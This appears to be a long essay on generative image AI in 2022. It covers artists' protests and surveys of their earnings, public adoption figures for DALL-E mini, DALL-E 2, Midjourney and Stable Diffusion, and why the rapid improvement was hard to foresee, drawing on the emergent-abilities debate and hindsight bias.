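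ArtStation, where professional artists show their portfolios to employers, refused to ban AI-generated images. In early December these images were appearing on the site's front page. On 9 December the character artist Dan Eder objected to seeing them next to work that had taken hundreds of hours, although he said he loved playing with Midjourney. By 14 December about 2,100 accounts had posted images with slogans such as "No to AI generated images", and these protest images took over the trending page, as Edwards reported in *Artists stage mass protest against AI-generated artwork on ArtStation*.

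ArtStation responded the same day, saying it didn't want to become "a gatekeeper with site terms that stifle AI research", according to Mezha.Media. It promised tags that would let artists forbid training on their work. Stability AI also announced that artists could opt out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 3. Artists had to find out about the scheme and register, but many thought companies should have to ask first. Some protesters hoped to spoil the generators' output, but the existing models had already finished training, so the protest couldn't affect them.

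### What artists gained from the tools

The 28 professionals Ko and colleagues interviewed were most enthusiastic about using generators to communicate, and 20 of them expected this to help. Bosses and clients often don't know what they want until they see it, so artists draw many drafts that are discarded. One designer had a client who wanted a design to feel both cold and warm. A concept artist thought a batch of generated pictures would give a team something to discuss before anyone started drawing. A projection designer who worked with dancers wanted to show them several pictures and ask which was closest to what they meant by "joy".

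Fourteen hoped the tools would help them break their habits. An illustrator said she might want to paint a purple night sky over a yellow house, but couldn't be sure the colours would work until she had spent a long time on it. A generator could show her in moments. Others saw uses for people who were new to a field or hadn't learned its software.

These were hopes formed after a short trial, but they explain how an artist could welcome the technology without wanting it to make the finished picture. People who couldn't draw also benefited. Kalu had wanted to make a series of comic books, which he thought would have taken him years alone, and Midjourney and Stable Diffusion made the project seem possible.

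One illustrator tried Midjourney during its testing period but stopped after learning that it had been trained on artists' work without permission. Haruka Fukui, a manga artist in Tokyo, considered using AI as an assistant but worried that it would reduce demand for illustrations. She said she wouldn't sue people who imitated her work for their own enjoyment, but might if they made money from it after she had objected.

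### How typical the objectors were

The ArtStation protest filled a web page, but we can't infer what most artists thought from 2,100 accounts. Surveys help, though their results depend heavily on how researchers recruited respondents.

The Glaze researchers surveyed 1,156 artists, about half of them part-time or freelance. Nearly all respondents (97%) expected AI imitation to make some artists' jobs less secure, and 78% expected it to affect their own job security. But Ortiz and other campaigners were helping the researchers, and professional artists shared the survey within their own groups. More than half of respondents were interested in steps such as joining a lawsuit, which is probably far above the share among all artists.

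*When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) gives answers from about 250 artists who were much less hostile:

| Statement | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers should have to disclose the art they train on | 81.0% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| AI models are a threat to art workers | 60.6% | 17.5% | 21.9% |
| AI art models are a positive development in art | 46.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| AI work in an artist's style should belong to that artist | 43.7% | 20.2% | 36.1% |

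The second and third rows add up to more than 100%, so some artists must have seen the models as both a threat and a good thing for art. Artists also disagreed about payment. About a fifth would have donated their work freely, and slightly more wanted no money as long as nobody else profited.

The protesters seem to have been fairly typical in worrying about jobs and wanting to know what companies had used. They were less typical in rejecting the technology altogether. Artists were almost evenly split on whether anyone should own pictures in their style. People outside the profession also mentioned jobs and copyright when Oppenlaender and colleagues surveyed visitors to a research event that October.

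### Commissions and earnings since 2022

The most detailed recent evidence comes from *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026). Between October 2025 and January 2026, they surveyed 378 visual artists, most of whom had to show a portfolio or other proof of their profession. Three quarters made their living mainly from art. Of those surveyed, 54% said that generative AI had reduced their income, while 43% were neutral. More said that it had hurt their job security or ability to keep clients (75%) and reduced their opportunities to earn (90%). This would fit a situation in which many artists have kept their existing clients but find it harder to get new ones.

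The artists' experiences varied. An art director had lost their job, and a graphic designer was living on one freelance contract, for work so specialised that it was hard to replace. An illustrator who also made traditional prints said AI had brought in more customers because people cared about handmade things. About a third of the artists said bosses or clients encouraged them to use AI, and about a third said bosses or clients discouraged it.

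These percentages probably exaggerate the average harm. Jiang and colleagues recruited mostly through social media and told people the survey was about AI's effects on their work, which would attract those with a grievance. Nearly all respondents disliked generative AI, and 88% never used it to make images. But artists who had already left the profession were less likely to take part, and some of them may have lost the most.

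Other evidence also points to less work and lower pay. *Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025) cites a study by Demirci and colleagues that found a significant drop in postings for writing and image-making jobs on freelance websites after ChatGPT and the image generators appeared. The study doesn't rely on artists' own impressions, but job postings don't show how much artists were paid. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025), a study of Chinese painters, cites research by Lu that found clients had pushed rates down because AI made the work quicker. Freelancers and people early in their careers suffered most, as the artist who feared for junior positions had expected. No official record of illustrators' earnings seems detailed enough to separate the effect of image generators from other changes in these years.

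In the Glaze survey, about a quarter of the artists said that AI had already affected their job security, and another 53% expected it to do so within three years, for a total of 77%. About three years later, 75% of Jiang's sample said that AI had made their jobs or clients less secure. The questions and samples differed, so the close match is partly luck. But artists' fears for their own work have proved much more accurate than Allen's announcement that art was over.

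Artists now also have to prove they made their own pictures. This had started by the autumn of 2022, when a Japanese artist answered accusations that she was secretly using AI by posting screenshots of the layers in her drawing software. In a paper by Jiang and colleagues, one artist says they now record themselves making most of their work in case someone accuses them of using AI.

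## How fast the public took up the tools

The artists' fears about imitation and lost work depended partly on how many people used image generators. By the end of 2022 millions did, but how many depends on what we count.

Companies published different measures of use, such as waiting-list sizes, registered accounts, daily users, images made and downloads. If someone joined the DALL-E 2 waiting list in May, got access in August, made twelve pictures that evening and never came back, they would add one name to the waiting list, one account, twelve images, and one daily user on a single day. A hobbyist who downloaded Stable Diffusion and made 10,000 pictures at home would add one download and probably nothing else.

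User counts can differ a lot even within one company. According to The Decoder's *Midjourney CEO*, Midjourney's Discord server had about a million users in the summer of 2022, but founder David Holz put the number of customers at several hundred thousand.

### DALL-E mini

The first text-to-image program to become a craze in 2022 was DALL-E mini, though its pictures were far worse than DALL-E 2's. Boris Dayma, an engineer in Texas, built it in July 2021 at an event run by Google and Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released the original DALL-E. Anyone could use it for free, and it produced nine pictures for each prompt. Dayma renamed it Craiyon in June 2022 at OpenAI's request.

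For ten months DALL-E mini got little attention outside the AI community. Brandwatch (2022), a company that tracks social media, found about 40 mentions a day at the end of May. A Tumblr post about it on 4 June got more than 200 shares that day, and interest on Twitter rose soon afterwards. By 10 June over 4,600 people were mentioning it. For comparison, 7,600 people had posted about DALL-E 2 in the whole week of its launch.

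It is less clear how many people used DALL-E mini. The Decoder's *DALL-E mini becomes Craiyon and hopefully the confusion stops now* cites Hugging Face's figure of up to 50,000 images a day, while The Algorithmic Bridge's *DALL·E Mini Won* gives 200,000 users a day. These figures can't both be right for the same day. At nine images per request, 50,000 images would be only about 5,600 requests. Even if Hugging Face counted each grid of nine as one image, there would be only one grid for every four users. Use was growing fast, so the figures may come from different weeks.

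Dayma, who created DALL-E Mini, hadn't expected the public's response. He told Al-Sibai, in *The Creator of That Viral Image Generating AI*, that he had to put his next model on hold because the server was too busy. Users asked for scenes such as Yoda robbing a liquor store, whereas Dayma's own most creative test prompt, according to Rao in *How the author of DALL-E Mini created the ultimate meme maker*, had been the Eiffel Tower on the moon.

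### The companies' figures

Altman announced in June that DALL-E 2 had reached a million sign-ups in two and a half months. The Decoder's *DALL-E 2 could become OpenAI's first money printer* reports that GitHub Copilot, the programming assistant, took six months to reach that number, and GPT-3 about two years. But OpenAI told Platformer in June that only a few thousand people had access to DALL-E 2, so nearly all of the million were still waiting.

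OpenAI published figures for actual use of DALL·E in *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) and again in *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022), when it began letting other companies build the model into their products. Stability AI (2022) published its own figures when it announced $101 million in funding, including the number of accounts on DreamStudio, its website for using Stable Diffusion. Its chief executive, Emad Mostaque, made a much larger claim, reported in The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion startup Stability AI raises $101 million*. Midjourney's membership figure comes from The Verge's interview with Holz, *‘An engine for the imagination’*.

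| Date in 2022 | System | Figure | Source | Could outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 May | DALL-E 2 | Over 3 million images since launch | Jang | No |
| June | DALL-E 2 | 1 million sign-ups | The Decoder | No |
| June | DALL-E mini | Up to 50,000 images a day | The Decoder | No |
| Early August | Midjourney | About 1 million Discord members | The Verge | Yes, Discord displays membership |
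| September | DALL-E 2 | Over 1.5 million users, over 2 million images a day | OpenAI | No |
| 17 October | Stable Diffusion | Over 200,000 developers had downloaded it | Stability AI | No |
| 17 October | DreamStudio | Over 1 million accounts, over 170 million images in total | Stability AI | No |
| October | Stable Diffusion | Over 10 million daily users "across all channels" | The Decoder | No |
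| 3 November | DALL-E 2 | Over 3 million users, over 4 million images a day | OpenAI | No |
| December | Lensa | Several million downloads | Estimates by app-analytics firms | The figure is itself an outside estimate |

Mostaque's figure of ten million is the hardest to assess. People were using Stable Diffusion in many other companies' apps and on their own computers, so the total could have been far higher than DreamStudio's, but Stability AI had no obvious way to count them all. Some of his other claims were disputed. According to PetaPixel's *‘So Many Things Don’t Add Up’* (2023), Forbes reported that he had listed four international organisations as partners in pitches to investors, and that three of them had no record of a partnership. His pitch documents apparently also claimed that Stability had "co-created" Midjourney, but Holz told Forbes that Mostaque had only made a very small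 donation. This doesn't show that the user figure was wrong, but it is a reason not to rely on it without other evidence.

Holz said that summer that Midjourney was already profitable, with about ten employees and no investors, even though it had to rent servers by the minute that he valued at $20,000 each. If he was right, many people must have liked the pictures enough to pay for them. Midjourney didn't publish accounts, so outsiders couldn't check this claim either, but the company lasted. Time (2025) put its users at more than 20 million and its reported revenue at $300 million by 2024.

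Lensa, a photo app from Prisma Labs, brought the technology to people who had never written a prompt. Its "magic avatars" became a craze at the end of 2022. Users uploaded ten to twenty selfies and paid a few dollars, and Stable Diffusion generated dozens of portraits of them as astronauts, fairies and so on. The app supplied the descriptions, so these people were not strictly using a text-to-image program, and it's debatable whether to count them.

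### How many pictures each person made

Dividing OpenAI's September figures gives the average output of a DALL-E 2 user:

2,000,000 images a day / 1,500,000 users ≈ 1.3 images per user per day

Each prompt returned four images, so the average user made about one request every three days, or ten a month. According to OpenAI, new users got 50 free requests in their first month and 15 in each later month, so the average user didn't need to pay.

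This average is rough because OpenAI rounded both numbers down to "more than" a round figure. It would be 1.1 if 1.9 million users made 2 million images, and 1.9 if 1.5 million users made 2.9 million. OpenAI also didn't define a user. If it counted everyone who had ever made a picture, many of them could have stopped by then.

An average also doesn't show how use was spread. The average would be the same if most people made a picture or two every day, or if a tenth of them made 13 a day and everyone else had lost interest. To tell which was closer to the truth, we would need to know how many people came back each week, and OpenAI didn't publish that.

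In November the average was still 1.3 images a day per user, although the number of users had doubled in about five weeks. The first testers were much more active, making 3 million images in the six weeks to 18 May, or about 71,000 a day. Even if there had been 2,000 testers throughout, which is probably too many, each would have made about 36 a day. OpenAI had picked many of them because they were artists or researchers, and they had a generous free allowance, so their activity was a poor guide to how the public would use the program.

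### Why it spread so quickly

Neither free access nor picture quality was enough by itself to make a text-to-image program popular. DALL-E mini had been free since July 2021, but few people cared about it until Dayma had improved it to what he called "a viral threshold" in an interview with the American broadcaster NPR, republished as MPR News' *When machine learning meets surrealist art meets Reddit, you get DALL-E mini* (2022). He thought it helped that the program could now draw recognisable celebrities in funny situations. DALL-E 2's launch had also made people curious about a program they weren't allowed to use. Yet DALL-E 2 got less attention than DALL-E mini, even though its pictures were far better. The Algorithmic Bridge's explanation was that people much preferred taking part to waiting for OpenAI's employees to share another picture.

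Trying a generator took little money or time. Midjourney gave new members 25 free credits. Cosmopolitan put a DALL-E 2 picture on its cover that summer with the line "And it only took 20 seconds to make." The Decoder called the line unfair because the magazine had needed several attempts and a good deal of creative work first. Still, someone who didn't like a picture could get another almost at once.

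The pictures also advertised the programs. Weird Dall-E, a Twitter account that collected DALL-E mini's strangest results, gained over a million followers between February and June. DALL-E 2's testers asked their followers for prompts, which let people without access join in. Midjourney made its free users work in public chatrooms. Holz told The Verge that people on their own didn't know what to ask for and would type "dog" and then, with some encouragement, "pink dog". In a group, somebody would answer "dog" with "space dog", somebody else would try "Aztec space dog", and people began to see what was possible. Holz had an interest in praising his own design, but the design does solve a problem for a program that starts with an empty text box.

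After August, much of the growth came through other companies' products rather than the laboratories' own websites. Developers could build Stable Diffusion into their products without asking permission, as Prisma Labs did with Lensa. In November OpenAI began selling developers similar access to DALL-E 2. Microsoft was adding it to its Bing search engine and a new design app, and the start-up CALA was using it to suggest clothing designs. A year-end round-up, *2022 was the year text to image AI went mainstream*, described image generation as "a must-have feature" in graphics software.

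### What people made

The best record of early use comes from Stable Diffusion's Discord server, where people could try the model before its public release. *DiffusionDB* (Wang, Montoya and colleagues, 2022) contains 14 million images from that server, made with 1.8 million different prompts. That averages nearly eight images per prompt, so people commonly generated several versions of the same idea.

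Most prompts were for art or photographs, and the photographs were mainly of objects or celebrities. One user wanted a watercolour of a keeshond puppy in muted colours, and another a black-and-white photo of an old couple smiling at each other. "Highly detailed" and "intricate" were among the most common phrases, along with Greg Rutkowski's name. Prompts were most often about 6 to 12 tokens (words or parts of words) long, with a second peak at 75, the model's limit. Many users were evidently writing long lists of instructions without knowing that the program cut off the end.

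Some users didn't understand the settings. One person asked for a cinematic photo of Superman and got a picture of a bowl of soup, because they had set the guidance to −1, which pushes the image away from the prompt.

Wang and colleagues also looked for harmful uses. More than 65,000 images came from prompts that mentioned Donald Trump and more than 48,000 from prompts that mentioned Joe Biden, together less than 1% of the collection. Some images showed politicians in handcuffs, and some prompts put female celebrities in sexual situations. Other prompts described false events, such as scientists putting microchips into a vaccine. It is unclear from the prompts whether the people who wrote them meant to deceive anyone or were joking.

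These users were not typical of the public. Wang and colleagues suspected that they were AI art enthusiasts who had used other generators, and 98.3% of the prompts were in English. The server also banned sexual images, so the collection understates demand for them. Each program's rules also affected what people made. DALL-E 2 blocked images of public figures, and DALL-E mini was popular largely because it allowed them. Some people had serious uses for the programs. Dayma said that small businesses that couldn't afford a designer used DALL-E mini for graphics, and OpenAI's users were planning children's books and film storyboards.

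### Later launches, and whether anyone predicted this

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Altman announced five days later that it had passed a million users. DALL-E 2 had taken two and a half months to get a million names on its waitlist and about five months to reach a million users. These times overstate the gap in demand, because OpenAI had limited access to DALL-E 2 but opened ChatGPT to everyone from the first day. But ChatGPT also kept growing much faster. Analysts at UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

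In March 2025 OpenAI put a new image generator inside ChatGPT. Brad Lightcap, its chief operating officer, said that more than 130 million people made over 700 million images in the first week. That is about 100 million images a day, 25 times DALL-E 2's rate in November 2022, from more than 40 times as many people. On average, each person made only five or six images. The new generator was much better, but it also launched to an enormous existing audience, whereas the 2022 systems started without one.

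Nobody seems to have published a forecast before 2022 of how many people would use such programs. Mario Klingemann came closest to predicting the craze of summer 2022 when he wrote in January 2021 that only a lack of open access was holding back a flood of strange memes. DALL-E mini proved him right, though its pictures were worse than the ones he had been looking at. Nine days before the Tumblr post about DALL-E mini, New Scientist guessed that the public would have to wait a while.

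OpenAI doesn't seem to have been planning for millions of users in the spring either. In May it set a rate of 1,000 new users a week. At that rate, reaching a million would have taken 19 years, though OpenAI hoped to speed up and did so in July. The slow start was partly a safety measure, so it is only indirect evidence of how much demand the company expected.

Holz foresaw very large demand, but thought computing power would hold it back. He said in the summer of 2022 that if ten million people wanted to use something like Midjourney, "there actually aren't enough computers". Three years later, Midjourney alone had twice that many users. But he was right that computing power could run short. In the first week of ChatGPT's new image generator, OpenAI temporarily limited requests because its processors couldn't keep up.

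## Why the improvement was hard to foresee

An event is unforeseeable if the information available beforehand gave no good reason to expect it. If the reasons existed but nobody put them together, the event was foreseeable but unforeseen. Sometimes a few people foresee an event that surprises everyone else.

A few people did foresee that AI would make good pictures on request. The market analyst Pease wrote early in 2022 that photorealistic generated content was only a matter of time, and Jeff Clune remembered predicting something similar in 2016. But nobody seems to have published a forecast that such pictures would arrive in 2022, or that the public would be making them by August. The harder question is whether people overlooked good reasons to expect this timing.

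There are at least six explanations of why so few people expected the improvement. We can test them because they have different implications for who should have been surprised. For example, laboratory staff should have been much less surprised than outsiders if their laboratories were hiding results, but they should have been surprised too if nobody knew how well the new methods would work together.

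### Nobody knew how well the parts would combine

Almost every part of the 2022 systems was public by the end of 2021, but knowing the parts isn't enough to predict how good the finished system will be. This explanation assumes that people developed the parts mostly separately, and that the combination worked much better than anyone could have guessed from each part's own results. If so, even specialists should have been surprised when someone first combined them.

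That is roughly what happened at OpenAI in 2021, when guidance helped much more than Aditya Ramesh and his colleagues had expected. In the GLIDE paper, Nichol and colleagues measured the effect by having people compare pictures from a small model (300 million parameters) and a large one (3.5 billion), with and without guidance. They converted the votes for realism into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons.

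| | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | −131.8 | 28.2 |
| Large model | −23.9 | 133.0 |

Guidance raised either model's rating by nearly 160 points, while making the model almost twelve times larger raised it by only about 105. People who had learned from GPT-3 to expect progress from scale could easily have missed this. The surprise was how much guidance helped, not how it interacted with size. The two gains added up, so someone who knew three of the four ratings could have predicted the fourth to within about three points.

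This explanation works less well for April 2022, because GLIDE had already combined diffusion, guidance and a large collection of captioned pictures, and OpenAI had published the results. Irpan also observed that people working on the same problem tend to develop the same good ideas within a few months of each other. This suggests specialists could see which combinations were worth trying, even if they couldn't tell how well they would work.

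### People judged by the look of earlier machine art

Many people had judged machine-made pictures by smeared portraits and DeepDream's dogs. If they expected later pictures to be only slightly better, their surprise should have depended on when they last looked. DALL-E 2 should have astonished people who had paid no attention since the Christie's sale in 2018, but not those who had studied GLIDE's pictures.

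This fits the New York Magazine photo editor who had dismissed the first DALL-E as a novelty, and people who thought of CLIP art as a surreal new style. It doesn't fit Ramesh or Emad Mostaque, who had access to the newest pictures and still expected progress to take longer.

People could also have avoided the mistake of judging by appearance, because machines could already make some realistic pictures. When Nichol and colleagues introduced GLIDE, they noted that models without prompts could sometimes make pictures that people couldn't distinguish from real ones.

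### Laboratories kept their results to themselves

Secrecy caused some delay, but a delay of a month or two can't explain a forecast that was wrong by years. Irpan's rule of thumb was that a model has probably existed for at least a month by the time its paper is public. If the surprise came from better pictures that outsiders couldn't see, people further from the laboratories should have been more surprised.

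Restricted releases probably did more to mislead people. OpenAI's free version of GLIDE was small and trained on a filtered collection of pictures. Nichol and colleagues compared it with a model of the same size trained on the full collection. Both could often make realistic pictures, but the second was much better at combining unusual ideas, such as a hedgehog using a calculator. Anyone who judged GLIDE by the free version would have underestimated what it could draw.

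Outsiders knew that companies published their best pictures, so they could dismiss good results as lucky ones. Without that knowledge, the selection should have made them expect too much. One participant in an online discussion of DALL-E 2 complained that cherry-picking made such systems hard to evaluate. A person who discounts every published picture will be surprised when their own requests turn out well. This may be why Casey Newton was most impressed by the pictures he requested himself.

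Even published results reached people unevenly, because laboratories bunch their announcements around a few conferences a year. Gwern thought that people pay attention to only two or three major announcements at a time, so nothing seems to happen for long stretches, and then there is a sudden flurry.

Four major models appeared between April and June 2022, and bunching like this can make steady progress feel like a jump. If laboratories made one important advance a month but announced them four at a time, a reader who noticed only two from each batch would miss half the year's progress and experience the rest as three shocks. But bunching can't explain why the best scores improved so sharply with GLIDE.

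Secrecy is a good explanation of why outsiders were more surprised than insiders. It doesn't explain why some insiders were surprised as well.

### Quality rose smoothly but usefulness has a threshold

Someone who needs one usable picture and keeps making requests until they get it will need 1/p attempts on average, where p is the probability that each attempt is usable. That is 50 attempts if one picture in 50 is usable, but only 4 if one in four is.

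These improvements can come from much smaller changes in the parts of a picture. Suppose six things all have to be right: the subject, face, hands, background, lighting and framing. If each is right with probability q, independently of the others, the whole picture is right with probability q⁶. The table uses GLIDE's speed of 15 seconds a picture on a single A100, an expensive processor.

| Share of pictures that are usable | Chance that each part is right | Average number of attempts | Average time |
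|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 52% | 50 | 12.5 minutes |
| 1 in 20 | 61% | 20 | 5 minutes |
| 1 in 10 | 68% | 10 | 2.5 minutes |
| 1 in 4 | 79% | 4 | 1 minute |

If this person can find a suitable stock photograph in four minutes, an improvement from 1 usable picture in 50 to 1 in 20 doesn't change what they do. The next improvement, to 1 in 10, makes them stop looking for stock photographs, even though each part of the picture has improved slightly less than before. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody seems to have measured the share of usable pictures in 2021 and 2022.

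If this explanation is right, people who followed the technology closely should have been less surprised by the pictures than by how useful they suddenly became. Ramesh's reaction fits this very well, since he was surprised by how soon the technology became useful. DALL-E mini's history fits too, since it was free for almost a year before it caught on.

The threshold also differs between users. A blurred face would ruin a magazine cover but not a joke about Yoda robbing a liquor store. We should therefore expect adoption to come in several waves as quality improves, with jokes first and demanding commercial work later.

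FID scores stalled for much of 2021 and then improved sharply with GLIDE, which weakens the claim that quality rose smoothly. The threshold probably made a real jump look larger than it was.

### The dispute over sudden abilities in language models

Researchers have had a similar argument about language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones.

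Two months before DALL-E 2, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) described how a model's specific abilities can be harder to predict than its average performance. As language models grew, their average error in predicting text fell along a smooth curve. But GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit additions right less than 1% of the time, compared with 8% for the 13-billion-parameter model and 80% for the 175-billion one. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, since a season's average is easier to predict than a particular day.

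Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps came from the choice of measure. Their reasoning is the same as in the example of the six parts. If a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability about p⁵. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the share of correct answers from 3% to 59%, which looks like the sudden appearance of an ability. But the average number of wrong digits falls from 2.5 to 0.5, in direct proportion to the change in p.

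They tested this by rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic according to how far each answer was from the correct one, and the jumps became gradual improvements. When they also gave the models more questions, small models that had seemed unable to do the sums got a few right. The same thing can happen with pictures. If one in 50 is usable, someone who tries ten has an 82% chance of seeing no usable picture, and could then easily conclude that the program can't do the job.

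Schaeffer and colleagues even produced an artificial jump with images. They chose images because, as far as they knew, nobody had observed abrupt jumps in vision models. They trained networks of different sizes to compress small photographs and rebuild them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks got larger, but when the researchers counted only the pictures with an error below a fixed limit, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. They concluded that the reported jumps in language models were probably produced by the analysis, though they didn't claim that language models can never gain an ability suddenly.

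Jason Wei replied in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, that an all-or-nothing measure is often the one people care about. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is no use to them. He also hadn't seen substantial evidence that a smooth measure could predict when the all-or-nothing score would rise.

Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares the situation to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Many real tasks also require several things to go right, and we may not know how to divide a task into those parts until someone has solved it.

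Others dispute how many of the jumps disappear. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that some remain even with continuous measures. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, makes a similar point about tasks such as modular arithmetic. Another survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), still described the suddenness of the jumps as contested.

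A follow-up study of multiple-choice tests, *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), helps explain why prediction stayed difficult. For about 90% of the questions in one science set, the probability that a model gave to the right answer closely followed the computing used to train it. When the researchers compared the right answer with the wrong ones on offer, this was true of only 40%. As training increases, a model can give a higher probability to the right answer and also to a particular wrong one.

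The closest evidence about image generators comes from Okawa, Lubana and colleagues' *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (2023). They trained small diffusion models on simple shapes that varied in form, colour and size, but left out some combinations, such as small blue triangles. When tested on small blue triangles, the model got the shape and size right well before the colour, so its overall success rose suddenly once it could change the colour. Adding up separate scores for the three properties made the progress look smooth, which Okawa and colleagues considered misleading because a correct picture needs all three. They warned against applying results from such a simple experiment directly to large generators.

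Gradual improvement in a program sometimes produces a sudden change in what people can do with it. Predicting that change requires tracking the improvement and knowing how much is enough. In 2021 researchers had FID, which is a poor guide to whether a picture is usable, and they didn't know what failure rate ordinary users would tolerate. The change was foreseeable in principle, but hardly anyone had the data to predict it.

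### People expected creative work to come last

If people assumed that creative work would be the hardest to automate, they had little reason to look for signs of progress in illustration. In that case, economists, commentators and many artists were probably more surprised by which job the new programs affected than by the technology itself, and image-generation researchers were probably the least surprised.

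This fits Frey and Osborne's low risk estimates for artists and the photo editor's confidence that the job was too human for a computer. It may also explain why Sam Altman didn't mention pictures in the predictions he published in March 2021. Secrecy can't explain the omission, because he was running OpenAI, which already had DALL-E.

Despite the assumption that creative work would be automated last, Engadget named stock photography and illustration as fields at risk soon after OpenAI announced the first DALL-E. The assumption was also only about order, so someone could hold it and still expect creative work to be automated in 2022, if they expected everything else to be automated sooner.

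### Hardly anyone had asked the question

Perhaps most people had never made a forecast about text-to-image AI. A forecast answers a specific question, such as "By what date will someone with no training be able to type a sentence and get a professional-looking picture?" If hardly anyone was asking this, we should find that many people were surprised but few had made predictions that failed.

This explanation matches what people wrote in 2020 and 2021, when only Mario Klingemann came close to answering the question. It also explains why people with very different knowledge could all be surprised. It doesn't explain why nobody asked, but some of the other explanations help. A person who thinks machine art means smeared faces, or that artists will be the last to lose work, has no obvious reason to wonder about next year's pictures.

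Scott Alexander made a precise, testable forecast about complicated prompts, but he was still far too optimistic about the timing. Forecasters also had little data to work from. In May 2022 Gwern knew of only one published curve relating diffusion models' quality to the computing they used, and thought poor settings had probably distorted it.

### What to predict on 1 January 2022

On 1 January 2022, a well-read person who had just finished the papers on GLIDE and latent diffusion would have known that judges strongly preferred GLIDE to DALL-E for realism, and that latent diffusion needed much less computing. They would have had to predict what text-to-image AI could do by December without knowing what any laboratory had in private.

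This is easier to assess as separate predictions. The probabilities below are judgements, and a sensible person could disagree with some by 15 or 20 percentage points.

| Prediction for the end of 2022 | Reasonable probability | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A laboratory publishes a model that people prefer to GLIDE | 95% | Yes, in May |
| A text-to-image model makes sharp pictures of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels | 85% | Yes, in April |
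| Anyone can use a model about as good as GLIDE | 55% | Yes, by August |
| A model that good runs on a home computer | 35% | Yes, in August |
| More than a million people use a model that good | 25% | Yes, by September |
| The best model reliably draws a horse riding an astronaut | 15% | No |

The first two were close to certain. GLIDE already used one diffusion model to make a small picture and another to enlarge it, so adding a second enlarger was an obvious next step. OpenAI could also simply train a larger version of GLIDE.

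Public access was much less certain. Other groups had imitated DALL-E within months, and outsiders could build on LAION's collection and the latent diffusion code. But OpenAI had withheld both of its best models, and the latent diffusion team's text-to-image results were still preliminary. Nothing in either paper suggested that a start-up would pay to train a better version and then give it away. Running such a model on a home computer was a further step. The number of users also depended on prices, publicity and how long companies kept people on waiting lists.

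The chance of all five successful predictions coming true can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, so this person should have put a probability of at most 25% on the year going as it did. They could have been confident that the pictures would get much better and still been reasonably surprised by how many people were making them. The improvement in quality was foreseeable, and a few people foresaw it. Public access in 2022 was a serious possibility, but not one that everyone should have predicted.

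### Hindsight bias

The problem with these probabilities is that someone chose them after finding out what happened. Once we know that an event occurred, we tend to think it was more predictable than it was, which is called hindsight bias. The classic experiments date from 1975, and *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints the original paper.

Fischhoff gave students short accounts of unfamiliar events, such as a war between British forces and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some weren't told the outcome, and others were told that one of four possible endings was the true one. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the account. In one group, students who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory a probability of 34%, while those told that the British won gave it 57%. Across all the events, being told that an ending had happened raised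 its estimated probability by 10.8 percentage points on average.

Telling people to ignore the outcome barely helped. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and the average increase was still 9.2 points. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read that the British had won gave more weight to a sentence about British officers learning caution after sharp setbacks.

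Later attempts to replicate the work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of replications, lists a successful one from 2021 with 890 participants and two failed ones from 2024 and 2025. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, but we can still use Fischhoff's figures to see how much it might matter here.

In the first experiment, learning the outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it. If hindsight affected the estimates for 2022 in the same way, we should halve the odds of everything that came true. The chance of public access then falls from 55% to 38%, of a model that runs on home computers from 35% to 21%, and of a million users from 25% to 14%. The chance of sharp, large pictures falls only from 85% to 74%. After this correction, it is still fair to say people could have expected better pictures, but less fair to blame anyone for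 not expecting Stable Diffusion.

The bias also affects which facts seem worth mentioning. GLIDE looks like an important warning now because DALL-E 2 followed it. If progress had stalled in 2022, an account of the stall could have cited GLIDE's failure to draw a car with triangular wheels as an obvious sign that diffusion was a dead end. The six explanations have the same weakness, because reasons for a surprise are easy to find after it has happened.

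Statements from before April 2022 are better evidence because the people who made them didn't know what was coming. Hindsight can't have influenced Pease's remark about photorealistic pictures, for example, but it could have influenced the decision to quote Pease rather than one of the many people who wrote about AI that winter and didn't mention pictures.
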